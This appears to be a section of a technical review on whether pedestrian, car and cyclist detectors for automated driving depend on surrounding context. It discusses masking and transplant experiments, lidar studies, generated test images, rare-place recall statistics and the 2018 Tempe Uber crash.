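A smaller experiment with only three classes (car, road and sidewalk) comes closest to the question of unusual places. A segmentation model trained only on photographs with at least two of the classes scored 0.520 on photographs with just one, and 0.646 when edited images were added to its training. A model trained on every photograph scored 0.670. However, in the same table, adding edited images lowered the overall score from 0.774 to 0.742 for the model trained on all the data, and raised it from 0.680 to 0.82 for the model trained on less. Shetty and colleagues call part of this surprising. The inconsistency suggests that results in this experiment vary a good deal between training runs.

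### Switching off the road inside a detector

Son and colleagues tested detectors on driving images and removed the road instead of nearby objects. Their main detector, from the Detectron2 software library, has the same two-stage design as Faster R-CNN. After training it on Cityscapes, they used the dataset's pixel labels to find the part of an early layer's output that corresponds to the road. They set every value there to zero, so that later layers received nothing from the road. They repeated this with the sky.

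They converted the resulting drop in performance, ΔD, into a "loss of information", −log(1 − ΔD), which grows faster than the drop. With natural logarithms, a drop of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a drop of nine tenths gives 2.30. Zeroing the road caused a much larger loss than zeroing the sky, and the loss was generally larger for small vehicles than for large ones.

The result for small vehicles is consistent with a detector that relies on the road when the vehicle itself is hard to see, but the zeros themselves could also produce it. At that stage, such networks usually keep one value for every 4 by 4 pixels, so a car 24 pixels high fills six rows of values and a car 240 pixels high fills sixty. Each later layer with 3 by 3 patches spreads the effect of the zeros one row further up into the car. After two layers, the effect has reached a third of the small car but only a thirtieth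 of the large one.

Son and colleagues made a wider comparison using a drop rate, the share of labelled objects that the detector finds in the normal image minus the share it finds with one surface removed. In Cityscapes, the detector found 76% of cars normally and 65% without the road, a drop rate of 0.11. Removing the road made it miss about one in seven of the cars it had found.

They computed this for every pair of object class and surface and arranged the results in a matrix for each dataset. In Cityscapes, whose classes include people, riders and bicycles as well as vehicles, most objects had their strongest association with the road. The same was true in images from CARLA, a driving simulator. In 200 labelled KITTI images, most objects had their strongest association with vegetation.

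The graphs that Son and colleagues draw from these matrices also use a normalised drop rate, which seems to be each value divided by the object's total over all surfaces. This can mislead because it highlights the strongest association even when every association is weak. Cars in Virtual KITTI appear to depend heavily on buildings, for example, but the underlying drop rate is 0.03. Drop rates for rare classes can also mislead because they are based on few objects. The KITTI set contains 19 buses, so their drop rates of 0.11 for sky and 0.05 for vegetation would amount to two buses and one bus.

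In a simulated CARLA scene with four vehicles, YOLOv8 detected three with the road visible and one with the road masked. This is a single image with no control, such as a mask of equal size elsewhere, so it illustrates context dependence but is weak evidence for it.

### A blank road is an unfamiliar road

Detectors are not trained on streets with the road blanked out, so removing it tests both whether a detector needs the road and whether it can handle a large blank area. Research on image classifiers shows that the blank area itself can matter a lot. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that convolutional networks misclassified images after a small part was removed, whichever part it was. In an example reproduced in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a ResNet-50 classifier labelled a flatworm with missing squares "crossword", probably because of the pattern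 of squares. A transformer, ViT-S, kept its original answer or gave another reasonable one.

How a region is blanked out also changes the result. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports that grey hurts performance less than black, and that deleting random squares of 16 by 16 pixels lowers accuracy faster than deleting the most important regions first. Performance fell far less in networks trained on images with grey patches. Zeroing a layer's output, as Son and colleagues did, may disrupt the network less than painting pixels black because many values in such layers are already zero, although a whole road of zeros still differs from what the network processed in training.

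The same doubt applies to their attempted remedy. When they hid random parts of the training images, the detector's drop rates fell and it had fewer strong associations. This may mean weaker context dependence, as they concluded, but a detector trained on images with missing pieces would also be less disturbed by a missing road, even if it relied on roads as much as before. AP on foggy images did rise, from 51.2% to 53.6%. A detector adapted to fog by another method instead formed stronger associations with the background, which makes sense if fog hides the vehicles' outlines.

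In a student project, *Interpretability of Pedestrian Detection*, Panigrahi and Liu tested Faster R-CNN on street video from the Caltech benchmark. When they set every pixel outside the pedestrians' boxes to zero, AP on 400 frames fell from 27.1% to 12.9%. The drop is striking because each pedestrian appeared in a lit rectangle on black, with little else to mistake for a person. But it doesn't show that the detector needs to see a street around pedestrians, because black frames with sharp borders are also unfamiliar to it. Zlotnikov and colleagues found that flat-colour backgrounds raised misses by only 13% on average, which suggests that removing the surroundings need not be so damaging, although they used everyday objects and different detectors.

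Inpainting avoids leaving a blank area, but it can also fail, sometimes in ways that are hard to notice. In *Data Augmentation Strategies for Robust Lane Marking Detection* (2025), a generator meant to replace the recording car's bonnet with road sometimes produced a flat patch, or a smooth shadow where lane markings should have been. *SparseWAM* (2026), which edits driving images to test a driving model, warns that such edits can leave the target partly visible or change the road layout without any error message. Removal is still easier than insertion. In *TrafficImag* (2026), the image editor GPT Image 2 succeeded in 90.0% of vehicle removals and 76.7% of insertions, because an inserted vehicle also needs the right lane, heading, scale and contact with the ground.

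The best test of the road's influence would put another surface in its place and compare several versions of the same image. The table gives invented percentages of cars found, starting from the 76% and 65% that Son and colleagues measured:

| Version of the road | Detector that needs a road | Detector that is upset by blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 76% |
| Erased and refilled with asphalt | 74% | 74% |
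| Replaced with grass | 66% | 73% |
| Blanked | 65% | 65% |

Both detectors lose 11 points when the road is blanked out, so blanking alone doesn't distinguish them. Refilling the road with asphalt measures the effect of editing itself, which lowers both scores by 2 points. Grass is an ordinary input for a network but isn't a road, and it lowers the first detector's score by another 8 points and the second's by only 1. A careful experimenter would also try gravel or pale concrete, to test whether the detector relies on roads in general or on dark asphalt specifically, and would keep the cars' shadows. The dataset labels the pixels under these shadows as road, so deleting the road also deletes a cue that comes from the car.

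### Riders and their bicycles

The bicycle is the most informative object near a cyclist. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, using the segmentation model DeepLabv3+ on Cityscapes. They replaced everything around an object with a constant colour, then searched for the smallest part of the surroundings that restored the model's original confidence in its label. Bicycles made up 22% of this necessary context for correctly labelled riders. For riders mislabelled as "person", bicycles made up 10% and buildings 24%. For pedestrians, bicycles made up 18% when the model mislabelled them as "rider" and 3% when it labelled them correctly. This behaviour is mostly sensible, since a bicycle is what makes a person a rider, and a vehicle that mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian has still detected a person. But if a parked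 car hides the bicycle, the model may mislabel the cyclist, which may lead the vehicle to predict the wrong speed.

### Crosswalks, lane markings and kerbs

No one appears to have published an experiment that erases only the crosswalk, the lane markings or the kerb from driving images and then counts how many road users a detector finds. This gap matters because these features distinguish a legal crossing from the middle of a road.

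The nearest evidence from a detector comes from unedited frames. Panigrahi and Liu sorted their Caltech images by where the pedestrians stood, and AP was 44.5% on sidewalks, 49.1% on crosswalks and 33.4% on neither. The last figure is lower than the other two by a statistically significant margin, but only just for sidewalks, and its interval runs from 23% to 43%. The comparison is also confounded, as is the one between streets with and without cars. Someone on a crosswalk is often directly in front of a waiting car, so they appear large and unobstructed, while someone on neither surface may be stepping out from between parked vehicles.

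Several recent projects edit street images, but they don't test how a road-user detector responds when the road, sidewalk or nearby objects are removed. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) produced 615 edited driving scenes, but the edits changed traffic lights, stop signs and pedestrians, and the system tested was a planner, which chooses the car's path. In 2025, a Clemson University team that included Long Cheng and Mashrur Chowdhury studied how artistic crosswalks affect a pedestrian detector for surveillance cameras, which involves repainting the road surface rather than removing it. *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?* (2026) repainted lane markings and crosswalks to study how people perceive streets. Of its 250 edits of various kinds, 177 passed an audit. In one that failed, the generator was supposed to refresh an existing crossing at a junction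 but painted a new one in the foreground.

A crosswalk should be one of the easier things to erase because its stripes are thin and surrounded by plain asphalt. An experimenter could remove the stripes without changing the pedestrian or the shadow, then repeat the edit on an equal area of empty asphalt as a control. Testing several hundred pedestrians taller than 80 pixels and several hundred shorter ones would show whether the stripes affect detection, and whether they do so only when the person is hard to see.

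## What do tests on road users themselves show?

The few tests on road users disagree, partly because they measure different things. Ten detectors scored lower on pedestrians in the road than on pedestrians beside it, but the scores were so low and the two groups so poorly matched that the road may not explain the difference. In a better-controlled test from 2026, a detector found 99.3% of the pedestrians and cars that researchers had added to the lane ahead of a moving vehicle. Lidar detectors and a driver-assistance camera have also identified objects that could not have been real.

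### Real pedestrians on and off the road

A pedestrian in the lane matters more to a vehicle than one on the sidewalk, so Yang and Peng (2024), in *PLoc*, argue that a benchmark should score the two separately. They took the images with people in them from ApolloScape, a collection of street videos from Chinese cities, and relabelled each pedestrian as on the road or not. They then tested ten detectors. The table shows the AP of four of them and the mean of all ten, calculated from the paper's results:

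| Detector | On road, all sizes | Off road, all sizes | On road, large | Off road, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.045 | 0.061 | 0.137 | 0.205 |
| Deformable DETR | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.107 | 0.119 |
| YOLOX | 0.061 | 0.080 | 0.184 | 0.225 |
| DDQ | 0.066 | 0.120 | 0.164 | 0.262 |
| Mean of ten | 0.047 | 0.066 | 0.150 | 0.211 |

AP was lower on the road for all ten detectors, by almost nothing for Deformable DETR and by nearly half for DDQ. One passage in the paper describes five detectors as better on the road, but this contradicts the paper's tables, abstract and conclusion and is almost certainly a mistake. The agreement among the ten detectors is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all ran on the same images with the same labels, so any peculiarity of the data would push them all in the same direction.

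The low scores are a bigger worry. DDQ, the best detector here, reached an AP of only 0.066 on the road, whereas the detectors in the elephant experiments had APs between 0.21 and 0.43 on COCO. Slightly misplaced boxes don't explain this, because DDQ's AP was still only 0.125 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Something more basic went wrong, perhaps in the training or the labels, and it may also have produced the gap.

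Confusion between the two labels could produce a gap without a single missed person. The separate scores suggest that the detectors had to output "on the road" and "not on the road" as different classes. A detector that boxes a pedestrian perfectly but picks the wrong class then gets a miss in one class and a false positive in the other. Suppose there are 100 people on the road and 400 off it, and the detector boxes all 500 but puts a tenth of each group in the wrong class:

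| | On road | Off road |
|---|---|---|
| Correct boxes | 90 | 360 |
| False positives | 40 | 10 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 69% | 97% |

The rarer class gets the lower score, but Yang and Peng don't report how many people each class contains, so the size of this effect is unknown. Such labels also require a detector to use the surface under a person, so the scores are a poor measure of how much it would use the surface if the labels didn't require it.

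Mean AP was 29% lower on the road, both for pedestrians of all sizes and for large pedestrians alone, so size does not explain the gap. If the detectors relied on the sidewalk to find people who are hard to see, the gap should be smaller for large pedestrians. Label confusion can affect pedestrians of any size, so it fits this result better.

Occlusion may also matter, since people in a city street often stand between vehicles, and the paper doesn't compare how visible the two groups are. Panigrahi and Liu found the highest AP for pedestrians on crosswalks, which are part of the road. Yang and Peng have no separate category for crosswalks, so they presumably count people on them as on the road. If so, the two results point in opposite directions, and differences in visibility could be the reason.

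An experimenter could still answer the question with the relabelled images by merging the two labels into one "person" class, retraining the detectors, and comparing recall on and off the road for people of similar height and visibility. Yang and Peng also propose giving pedestrians on the road twice the weight of others in training, but they don't report training a detector that way.

### Moving cars in lidar scans

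A lidar scan is a cloud of points, each with a position and a reflection strength, so an experimenter can transplant a car by moving its points. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) did this with cars from KITTI. They tested three detectors: Apollo 5.0, which uses a top-down view of the scan; PointPillars, which divides the scan into vertical columns; and PointRCNN, which processes individual points.

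In the first experiment, the researchers chose 100 cars that other objects partly hid from the sensor. They moved each car's points to an unobstructed spot 5 to 8 metres in front of the sensor without changing their arrangement. All three detectors still found every car. In 99.5% of cases the confidence changed by less than 10%, so a score of 0.80 would have stayed between 0.72 and 0.88. They repeated this with 100 cars more than 30 metres away, and 99.5% of the scores changed by less than 7.5%.

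These stable scores are errors, because the moved cars are physically impossible. A real car 6 metres from the sensor returns about 2,000 points and spans about 15 degrees of the sensor's view. One of the hidden cars had 38 points and spanned less than 5 degrees after the move, and all three detectors accepted it. A real car at that distance could return so few points only if something blocked the sensor's view of it, and the scene contained no such obstruction.

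Sun and colleagues blame the design of the detectors. A detector has to draw a full box around a car from whatever part is visible, and its convolutions respond mainly to points close together. The hidden car and the object hiding it are metres apart, so the network may never learn that one causes the gaps in the other. Detectors also discard much of the information about distance. PointRCNN, for example, measures each point from the centre of the proposed box rather than from the sensor.

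Training may be another cause. The usual recipes for PointPillars and PointRCNN paste labelled objects from other scans into each training scan. A half-hidden car can be pasted without the lorry that hid it, so the network learns from examples like the impossible car in the first experiment, correctly labelled as cars. But pasted objects normally keep their original distance from the sensor, so pasting can't easily explain why the detectors still detected a car when a distant car's sparse points were placed at 6 metres. Training the same detector with and without pasting would show how much of the first result comes from pasting.

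The main limitation is that Sun and colleagues didn't test cars in unusual places, such as on a sidewalk or in a field. They removed the object in front and changed the distance, but a few metres straight ahead is an ordinary place for a car. Their detectors ignored those two parts of the context but may still use others. The study also covered only cars, because detection of pedestrians and cyclists was not yet good enough. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024) describes a program called MetaLiDAR that inserts, deletes and moves objects in scans and checks whether the detections stay consistent, so the tools for a broader test exist.

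Newer lidar work inserts people and cyclists into training data rather than test scenes. *Geometric Refinement and Distributional Alignment for Sim2Real Roadside LiDAR Detection* (2026) describes adding synthetic pedestrians and cyclists to scans from roadside sensors, with the number of points on each figure matched to its distance. Older detectors ignored this relation between point count and distance, and the matching at least keeps errors in it out of the training data.

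*Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) trained a detector on simulated scans with synthetic pedestrians placed on open ground. On real scans, two thirds of its confident pedestrian boxes fell on bollards, bins, sign posts, shrubs, parked bikes and similar clutter, none of which appeared in the simulated scenes. A detector that has seen people only on empty ground gets little training in telling them apart from other objects of the same size. The paper then added eight kinds of street clutter to the training scans as background.

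### Signs on leaves and people on buses

Camera-based detectors can also mistake images for real objects. In *bAdvertisement*, Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) tested the Mobileye 630 PRO, a windscreen camera that warns the driver about hazards and reads traffic signs. They projected signs onto the leaves of a tree from 2.5 metres away and drove towards it at about 25 km/h. The device reported the projections as real signs. It also accepted signs in the wrong colours projected onto a white screen. In a separate example, a ResNet detector marked a person in a bus advertisement as a real person.

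Nassi and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their conclusion that the Mobileye device ignores a sign's context. The device either displays a sign or does not, so the leaves could have lowered its internal score a good deal without changing the display. Overgrown trees surround plenty of real signs, so leaves are a fairly plausible background. The test also used a traffic sign rather than a road user, so it doesn't show how the device treats a person in the wrong place.

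The bus advertisement is a better example of why ignoring context can be dangerous. A printed person can be sharp, well lit and life-sized, so a detector that used only the figure would have to classify it as a real person. The surroundings show that it isn't one, because its feet don't touch the ground and it lies flat against the side of a bus. A vehicle that brakes hard for the image risks being hit from behind.

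Support and size are physical checks that apply on every road. How often people appeared on motorways is a fact about the training images, and a detector that relies on it could miss a pedestrian on a motorway. A designer would therefore want a detector to rely heavily on support and size and only lightly on how often people appeared there. An experimenter could measure this by pasting the same image of a woman onto the lane and onto the rear door of a lorry. A good detector would draw a box around her only in the lane.

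### Adding pedestrians and cars to driving images

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to transplanting road users into a traffic lane. The benchmark adds a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car to real driving images from two datasets, NAVSIM and PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles. Each object is placed directly in the recording car's path, where its front bumper would be 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds later.

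They rendered the objects from 3D models, 42 of people and seven of cars, so they didn't have to cut anything out of a photograph. For each image they estimated the ground from lidar points, placed the object on it, added a soft shadow, hid any part that a closer object would block, and matched the blur and colour to the camera. The new image differs from the original only in the pixels of the object and its shadow, so the two can be compared directly.

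To check that the objects were recognisable, they ran D-FINE-X, a detector trained on general photographs, on the edited images. An object counted as found if a box of the right class had a score and an IoU of at least 0.5 and the original image had no such box there. Across about 51,000 images, the detector found 99.3% of the objects:

| Added object | NAVSIM | PhysicalAI |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing pedestrian | 99.7% | 97.5% |
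| Standing pedestrian | 99.9% | 97.6% |
| Stationary car | 99.8% | 98.6% |

Theodoridis and colleagues did not test the same figures on a sidewalk, but even if the detector had found every figure there, the lane would have lowered its overall detection rate by only 0.7 points. The figures' synthetic look evidently did little harm either. The result is strong evidence that standing in a city lane doesn't make an up-to-date detector miss a clearly visible person a short distance ahead.

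The test doesn't resolve the harder cases. The vehicles were travelling at 5 to 40 km/h, so at constant speed even the farthest objects were only about 22 metres away. In the PhysicalAI images, which include more night scenes, the detector found 98.5% of crossing pedestrians at 0.5 seconds and 95.8% at 2.0 seconds. Most of the missed objects were poorly lit or only partly in view. An ideal detector would rely on context in these conditions, but the test has no control there to separate the effect of the lane from the effect of darkness.

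D-FINE-X was also trained on general photographs, which show people in many kinds of places. A detector trained only on city driving might rely more on the sidewalk as a cue for detecting people. Theodoridis and colleagues could supply the missing control with fairly little extra work, because they also made images with the same kinds of objects outside the vehicle's path, which they used to train a driving model.

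That driving model was one of the six systems they had built the benchmark to test, all of which turn camera images directly into a planned path. The systems reacted weakly, and in the best case 62% of the plans were still unsafe. Two of them, Nvidia's Alpamayo models, write a short explanation before planning. They usually mentioned the added pedestrian and the need to slow down or stop, but then mostly planned too little braking to avoid a collision. A vehicle can therefore fail to stop for a person it has recognised, so a planned collision is poor evidence of a missed detection. Theodoridis and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 that edit hazards into or out of driving images, but these also measure the planned path.

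### What image generators add

Image generators make it easy to test many positions. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion to draw unusual objects, such as animals and household items, on roads. They tested five detectors, four of which look for whatever a text prompt names. With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO missed 14% of real objects (25 of 179) and 16% of generated ones (582 of 3,539). With "something on the street", it missed 44% and 54%, so the prompt's wording affected the miss rate far more than whether the objects were real.

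The misses were concentrated in particular scenes. Across four generated datasets with different objects in the same places, the number of misses per scene correlated at 0.90 to 0.96. To find out why, Mütze and colleagues made 2,000 copies of each of several street scenes and drew an object at a random point on the road in each copy. The misses clustered in parts of the road that differed by scene, prompt and detector. Clusters also appeared when every object was a robot.

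Every object was on the road, so the type of surface can't explain the clusters. Size may explain some of them. The generator always filled a box 130 pixels high, whatever the distance. With a level camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, an object filling that box is 2.8 metres tall if its base is 70 pixels below the horizon, and 65 centimetres tall if its base is 300 pixels below it. The generator also drew a new object each time, and it may draw worse ones in some parts of the picture. The design would be excellent for road users if the experimenter used one fixed pedestrian, scaled her to the distance and placed her on the sidewalk as well as the road.

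Editing artefacts are less of a problem than they were. *MObI* (2025) describes a generator that edits camera images and lidar scans together. The researchers replaced 372 objects in nuScenes, a driving dataset, with generated versions of the same objects. BEVFusion, a detector that combines both sensors, did only slightly worse, and its boxes for the untouched objects hardly changed. This test provides the re-pasting control that most transplant experiments lack, but only for objects in their ordinary places.

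Screening edited scenes for realism can lead researchers to discard the unusual cases that a context test needs. In *AutoMT* (2025), people rated 118 edited driving scenes. One edit was meant to add a group of pedestrians crossing the road, but the generator also removed some trees. A rater called another scene unrealistic because pedestrians rarely appear in such a setting. That is a fair comment on realism, but in a context test, raters should judge the light, scale and contact with the ground, and leave the choice of place to the experimenter.

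Developers who insert road users into training images often choose typical places for them too. *Scene-Aware Location Modeling for Data Augmentation in Automotive Object Detection* (2025) describes a program that estimates where objects usually occur and places new ones accordingly on road, terrain or sidewalk. Positions that are rare in the original data would then stay rare.

How well the generator draws people also affects the detector's accuracy. *BodyBridge* (2026) added about 900 generated frames to a detector's training set, in nine versions that differed only in how the people and scenes looked. The most faithful version left AP on KITTI roughly unchanged, and less faithful ones lowered it by 0.010 to 0.039.

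Road-user detectors get little of this attention. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, reviewed 91 studies and found that most concern scenario-based testing, which checks how a driving system handles a whole traffic situation.

### Finding unusual cases in real recordings

In unedited recordings, as in the ApolloScape images, people on the road may simply be harder to see. To account for this, Hagn and Grau (2022), in *Validation of Pedestrian Detectors by Classification of Visual Detection Impairing Factors*, list factors that make a pedestrian hard to see, such as occlusion and low contrast, and train a classifier that uses only those factors. The classifier identifies pedestrians whom the detector misses even though they should be detectable. On CityPersons and EuroCity Persons, another set of street photographs, these misses revealed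 biases related to pose, ethnicity and geographical location.

Hagn and Grau's method for finding gaps in training data could also test whether the surface a person stands on affects detection. Suppose a detector misses 30 of 200 people on the road, and poor visibility accounts for 22 of them. The other 8 were easy to see, so the road may have caused those misses. If the detector misses only 2 easily visible people out of 200 on the sidewalk, the road probably matters. This conclusion could be wrong if the analysis omits a factor that affects visibility. For instance, if it left out motion blur and people on the road were blurred more often, misses caused by blur would be attributed to the road.

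The experimenter also needs enough examples of people in unusual places. In *Context-based Motion Retrieval using Open Vocabulary Methods for Autonomous Driving*, Englmeier, Büttner and colleagues (2025) built a search tool that could help find them. They automatically labelled the movement and surroundings of the person in each of 27,466 two-second clips from the Waymo Open Dataset. To identify the surface under the person, a segmentation network labels the pixels in the bottom 5% of the person's bounding box as road, crosswalk, sidewalk and so on.

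A user can then search with a written description. For "A person is running on the road", two of the first five results showed someone suddenly running into the street ahead of the vehicle. The search is far from reliable. The correct description ranked first for 48.2% of test clips and among the first five for 69.9%. An experimenter who wants clips of people on the road could filter by the surface labels instead.

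The boxes come from the dataset's own labels rather than the detector under test, so the sample keeps people the detector misses. This is an advantage over generated sets that a detector has filtered. The main drawback is that Englmeier and colleagues kept only boxes at least 90 pixels high and 35 wide. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall is 90 pixels high at about 19 metres, so the sample leaves out more distant people, for whom context should matter most. The surface label describes only the middle frame of each clip and can miss the moment when someone steps off the kerb. Englmeier and colleagues did not run a detector on the clips, so the comparison has yet to be made.

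### Cyclists and other gaps

The experiments on driving data that vary or control where a road user is cover very few combinations:

| Road user | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | On and off city roads; close ahead in the lane | No published comparison found |
| Car | Close ahead in the lane | Hidden and distant cars moved close ahead |
| Cyclist | No published comparison found | No published comparison found |

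The table does not cover motorways, cars on sidewalks, or controlled tests of pedestrians more than about 25 metres ahead. The compatibility scores on unedited photographs do not fill the gap for cyclists, because COCO labels a person and a bicycle separately and has no class for a rider.

Results for pedestrians may not apply to cyclists. The bicycle that identifies a cyclist is easily hidden, and a cyclist on a motorway appears without the usual surface or other cyclists nearby. A person pushing a bicycle across a road, as in the fatal Tempe crash of 2018, is even harder to classify. A tester would have to decide in advance whether a "pedestrian" box around such a person counts as correct, and should report missed people separately from mislabelled people.

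Theodoridis and colleagues' method would suit this test well. An experimenter could render the same cyclist on a cycle lane, in a traffic lane, on a sidewalk and on a motorway's hard shoulder, at 20, 40 and 80 metres, by day and by night. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a rider 1.7 metres tall on the bicycle would be 85, 43 and 21 pixels high at those distances, ranging from a clear figure to a blurred one.

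## What does this mean for road users in unusual places?

A detector can have a high average score and still miss half the people in one rare place. Because the surroundings change little from one frame to the next, these misses tend to persist and delay braking. Lidar, radar and tracking reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. In the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, for example, the car hit a pedestrian whom its radar and lidar had detected more than five seconds earlier.

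### How an average hides a rare place

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, 2% of them on motorways, and a detector finds 90% of pedestrians everywhere. It misses 1,000. If its recall on motorways drops to 50%, overall recall becomes

0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 50% = 89.2%

The detector now misses 100 pedestrians on motorways instead of 20, but overall recall drops by only 0.8 points. An update could even raise overall recall. If the new version finds 91% of pedestrians elsewhere and 50% of those on motorways, overall recall is 90.2%, although it misses five times as many people on motorways.

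A separate score for motorways helps only if the test set is large. Among 1,000 pedestrians, 20 would be on motorways. If the detector found 10 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its recall there would be about 27% to 73%. Developers therefore have to deliberately collect or create images of rare places, which is the main practical reason for doing transplants.

### Rare in images, common in fatal crashes

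A place's share of images is a poor guide to how much it matters. NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026), a fact sheet from the US road safety regulator, reports that 7,080 pedestrians were killed in traffic in 2024, 73% of them away from intersections, 18% at intersections and 9% in other places. The last group includes sidewalks, shoulders and medians, so most of the 73% were probably on the roadway itself. Some may have been on a marked crosswalk between intersections, which NHTSA does not count separately. GHSA's 2026 release reports that 15% of pedestrian deaths in 2024 were on freeways and interstates, the US equivalent of motorways.

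The next table applies different weights to the same detector, which finds 50% of pedestrians in the rare place and 90% elsewhere:

| Weight of the rare place | Source of the weight | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Invented share of pedestrians in the test images | 89.2% |
| 15% | Share of US pedestrian deaths on motorways in 2024 | 84.0% |
| 73% | Share of US pedestrian deaths away from intersections in 2024 | 60.8% |

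I wouldn't use any of these as a single score. Deaths also depend on speed, darkness and what human drivers failed to notice. The 50% is also invented, and the controlled test of pedestrians in a city lane found almost no loss at short range. But the table shows that a place can be nearly absent from a dataset yet common in fatal crashes, so recall should be reported separately for each type of place.

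### From a missed frame to a late reaction

A car's detector processes many frames per second, and missing a pedestrian in one frame rarely matters. A tracker, a program that links detections from successive frames into one moving object, can keep following the pedestrian through a short gap in detections, but a long run of misses is dangerous.

If misses in different frames were independent, long runs of them would be very rare. At 90% recall, the probability of five misses in a row is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. At 70% recall, it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024.

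However, frames are not independent, because a pedestrian on bare asphalt in one frame is still on bare asphalt a tenth of a second later, in the same coat and the same light. A recall of 90% on single images doesn't show whether the detector misses each pedestrian in a tenth of the frames or misses a tenth of the pedestrians in every frame. In the second case, the probability of five misses in a row is 0.1, ten thousand times the figure for independent frames. Real detectors probably fall somewhere in between. If a detector that has just missed a pedestrian has an 80% chance of missing her again in the next frame, the probability is 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.04.

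A tracker can link low-scoring boxes and build up confidence over several frames, but this fails for objects that have no candidate box. In ContextShift, such objects became more common on the least typical backgrounds.

As the car gets closer, the pedestrian grows in the image, and at some point the evidence from her own pixels is strong enough. Context dependence would then appear as late detection. Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian on a crosswalk once she is 40 pixels tall, but on bare road only once she is 80 pixels tall. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a person 1.7 metres tall, that means 42 metres and 21 metres. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres per second, so the difference is 1.5 seconds. The table assumes that the car starts braking half a second after detection, at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road:

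| Height when detected | Distance | Car at 50 km/h | Car at 70 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 pixels | 42 m | Stops 22 m short | Stops 6 m short |
| 60 pixels | 28 m | Stops 8 m short | Hits her at 39 km/h |
| 80 pixels | 21 m | Stops half a metre short | Hits her at 53 km/h |

If the delay in the bottom row were one second longer, the car at 50 km/h would hit her at about 49 km/h. The same loss of detection range can therefore be harmless at one speed and fatal at a slightly higher one, and recall doesn't measure this difference.

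### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, where there was no crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car with an experimental automated driving system. Street lamps lit the road, which was dry. The account in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, includes the system's own record of the last seconds:

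| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
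| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the system reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions and predicted its path as if it had just appeared. It treated objects in the class "other" as stationary because they had no expected destination. It did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it worried about false alarms. After that second it planned only a gradual slowdown, because its design ruled out maximum braking when braking could no longer prevent the collision.

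The system detected her early enough to stop. It could decelerate at no more than 7 m/s², and its braking could build up no faster than 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph (72 km/h) needs about 42 metres to stop. She was roughly 110 metres away when first detected and still about 47 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction at that point would have left just enough room. At 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained.

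The human operator, whose job was to watch the road, looked down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as one of the contributing factors.

NTSB says the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". But in its more detailed description of the software, NTSB says only that pedestrians away from a crosswalk received no explicit goal. The system could still predict a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. This rule applies after classification, so it can explain a bad path prediction but not why the system labeled her a "vehicle" and a "bicycle". The bicycle she was pushing and the darkness are plausible reasons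 for those labels.

An assumption of this kind is an omission from Uber's design, so an engineer can find it by reading the specification and correct it by changing the software. Uber later changed the system to keep an object's history when the classification changes. A co-occurrence that a detector learns is spread over the network's weights, so finding it takes an experiment. Correcting it takes different training, which may not work well. Retraining YOLO26m on swapped backgrounds, for example, helped very little.

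The crash shows that an assumption about place can contribute to a death, but it isn't evidence that Uber's camera detector depended on context. The system combined cameras, radar and lidar, and in the NTSB's timeline every classification came from radar or lidar. Uber could have tested the camera detector by adding a crosswalk under the woman's feet in the recording and comparing the detector's output on the original and edited versions.

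### How far lidar, radar and tracking compensate

Lidar and radar measure distance, so a person in the lane returns a signal whatever the surrounding road looks like. This makes them a good backup for a camera detector that relies on the scene. In Tempe, they detected a solid object 5.2 seconds before impact, which a context-dependent camera might have missed.

The safeguard works only if the rest of the system responds to objects it can't classify. Two lidar positions a second apart would have shown something moving sideways at walking pace, whether the label was "bicycle" or "other". Uber's system didn't use that movement until the label was stable. A safer design would keep the positions and predict movement from them while the label is still uncertain, though it would sometimes brake unnecessarily for objects such as blown litter.

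Classifying objects from lidar has part of the same problem, because networks learn that task from examples too. The lidar detectors that accepted physically impossible cars seem to ignore some parts of context, but that experiment did not include people.

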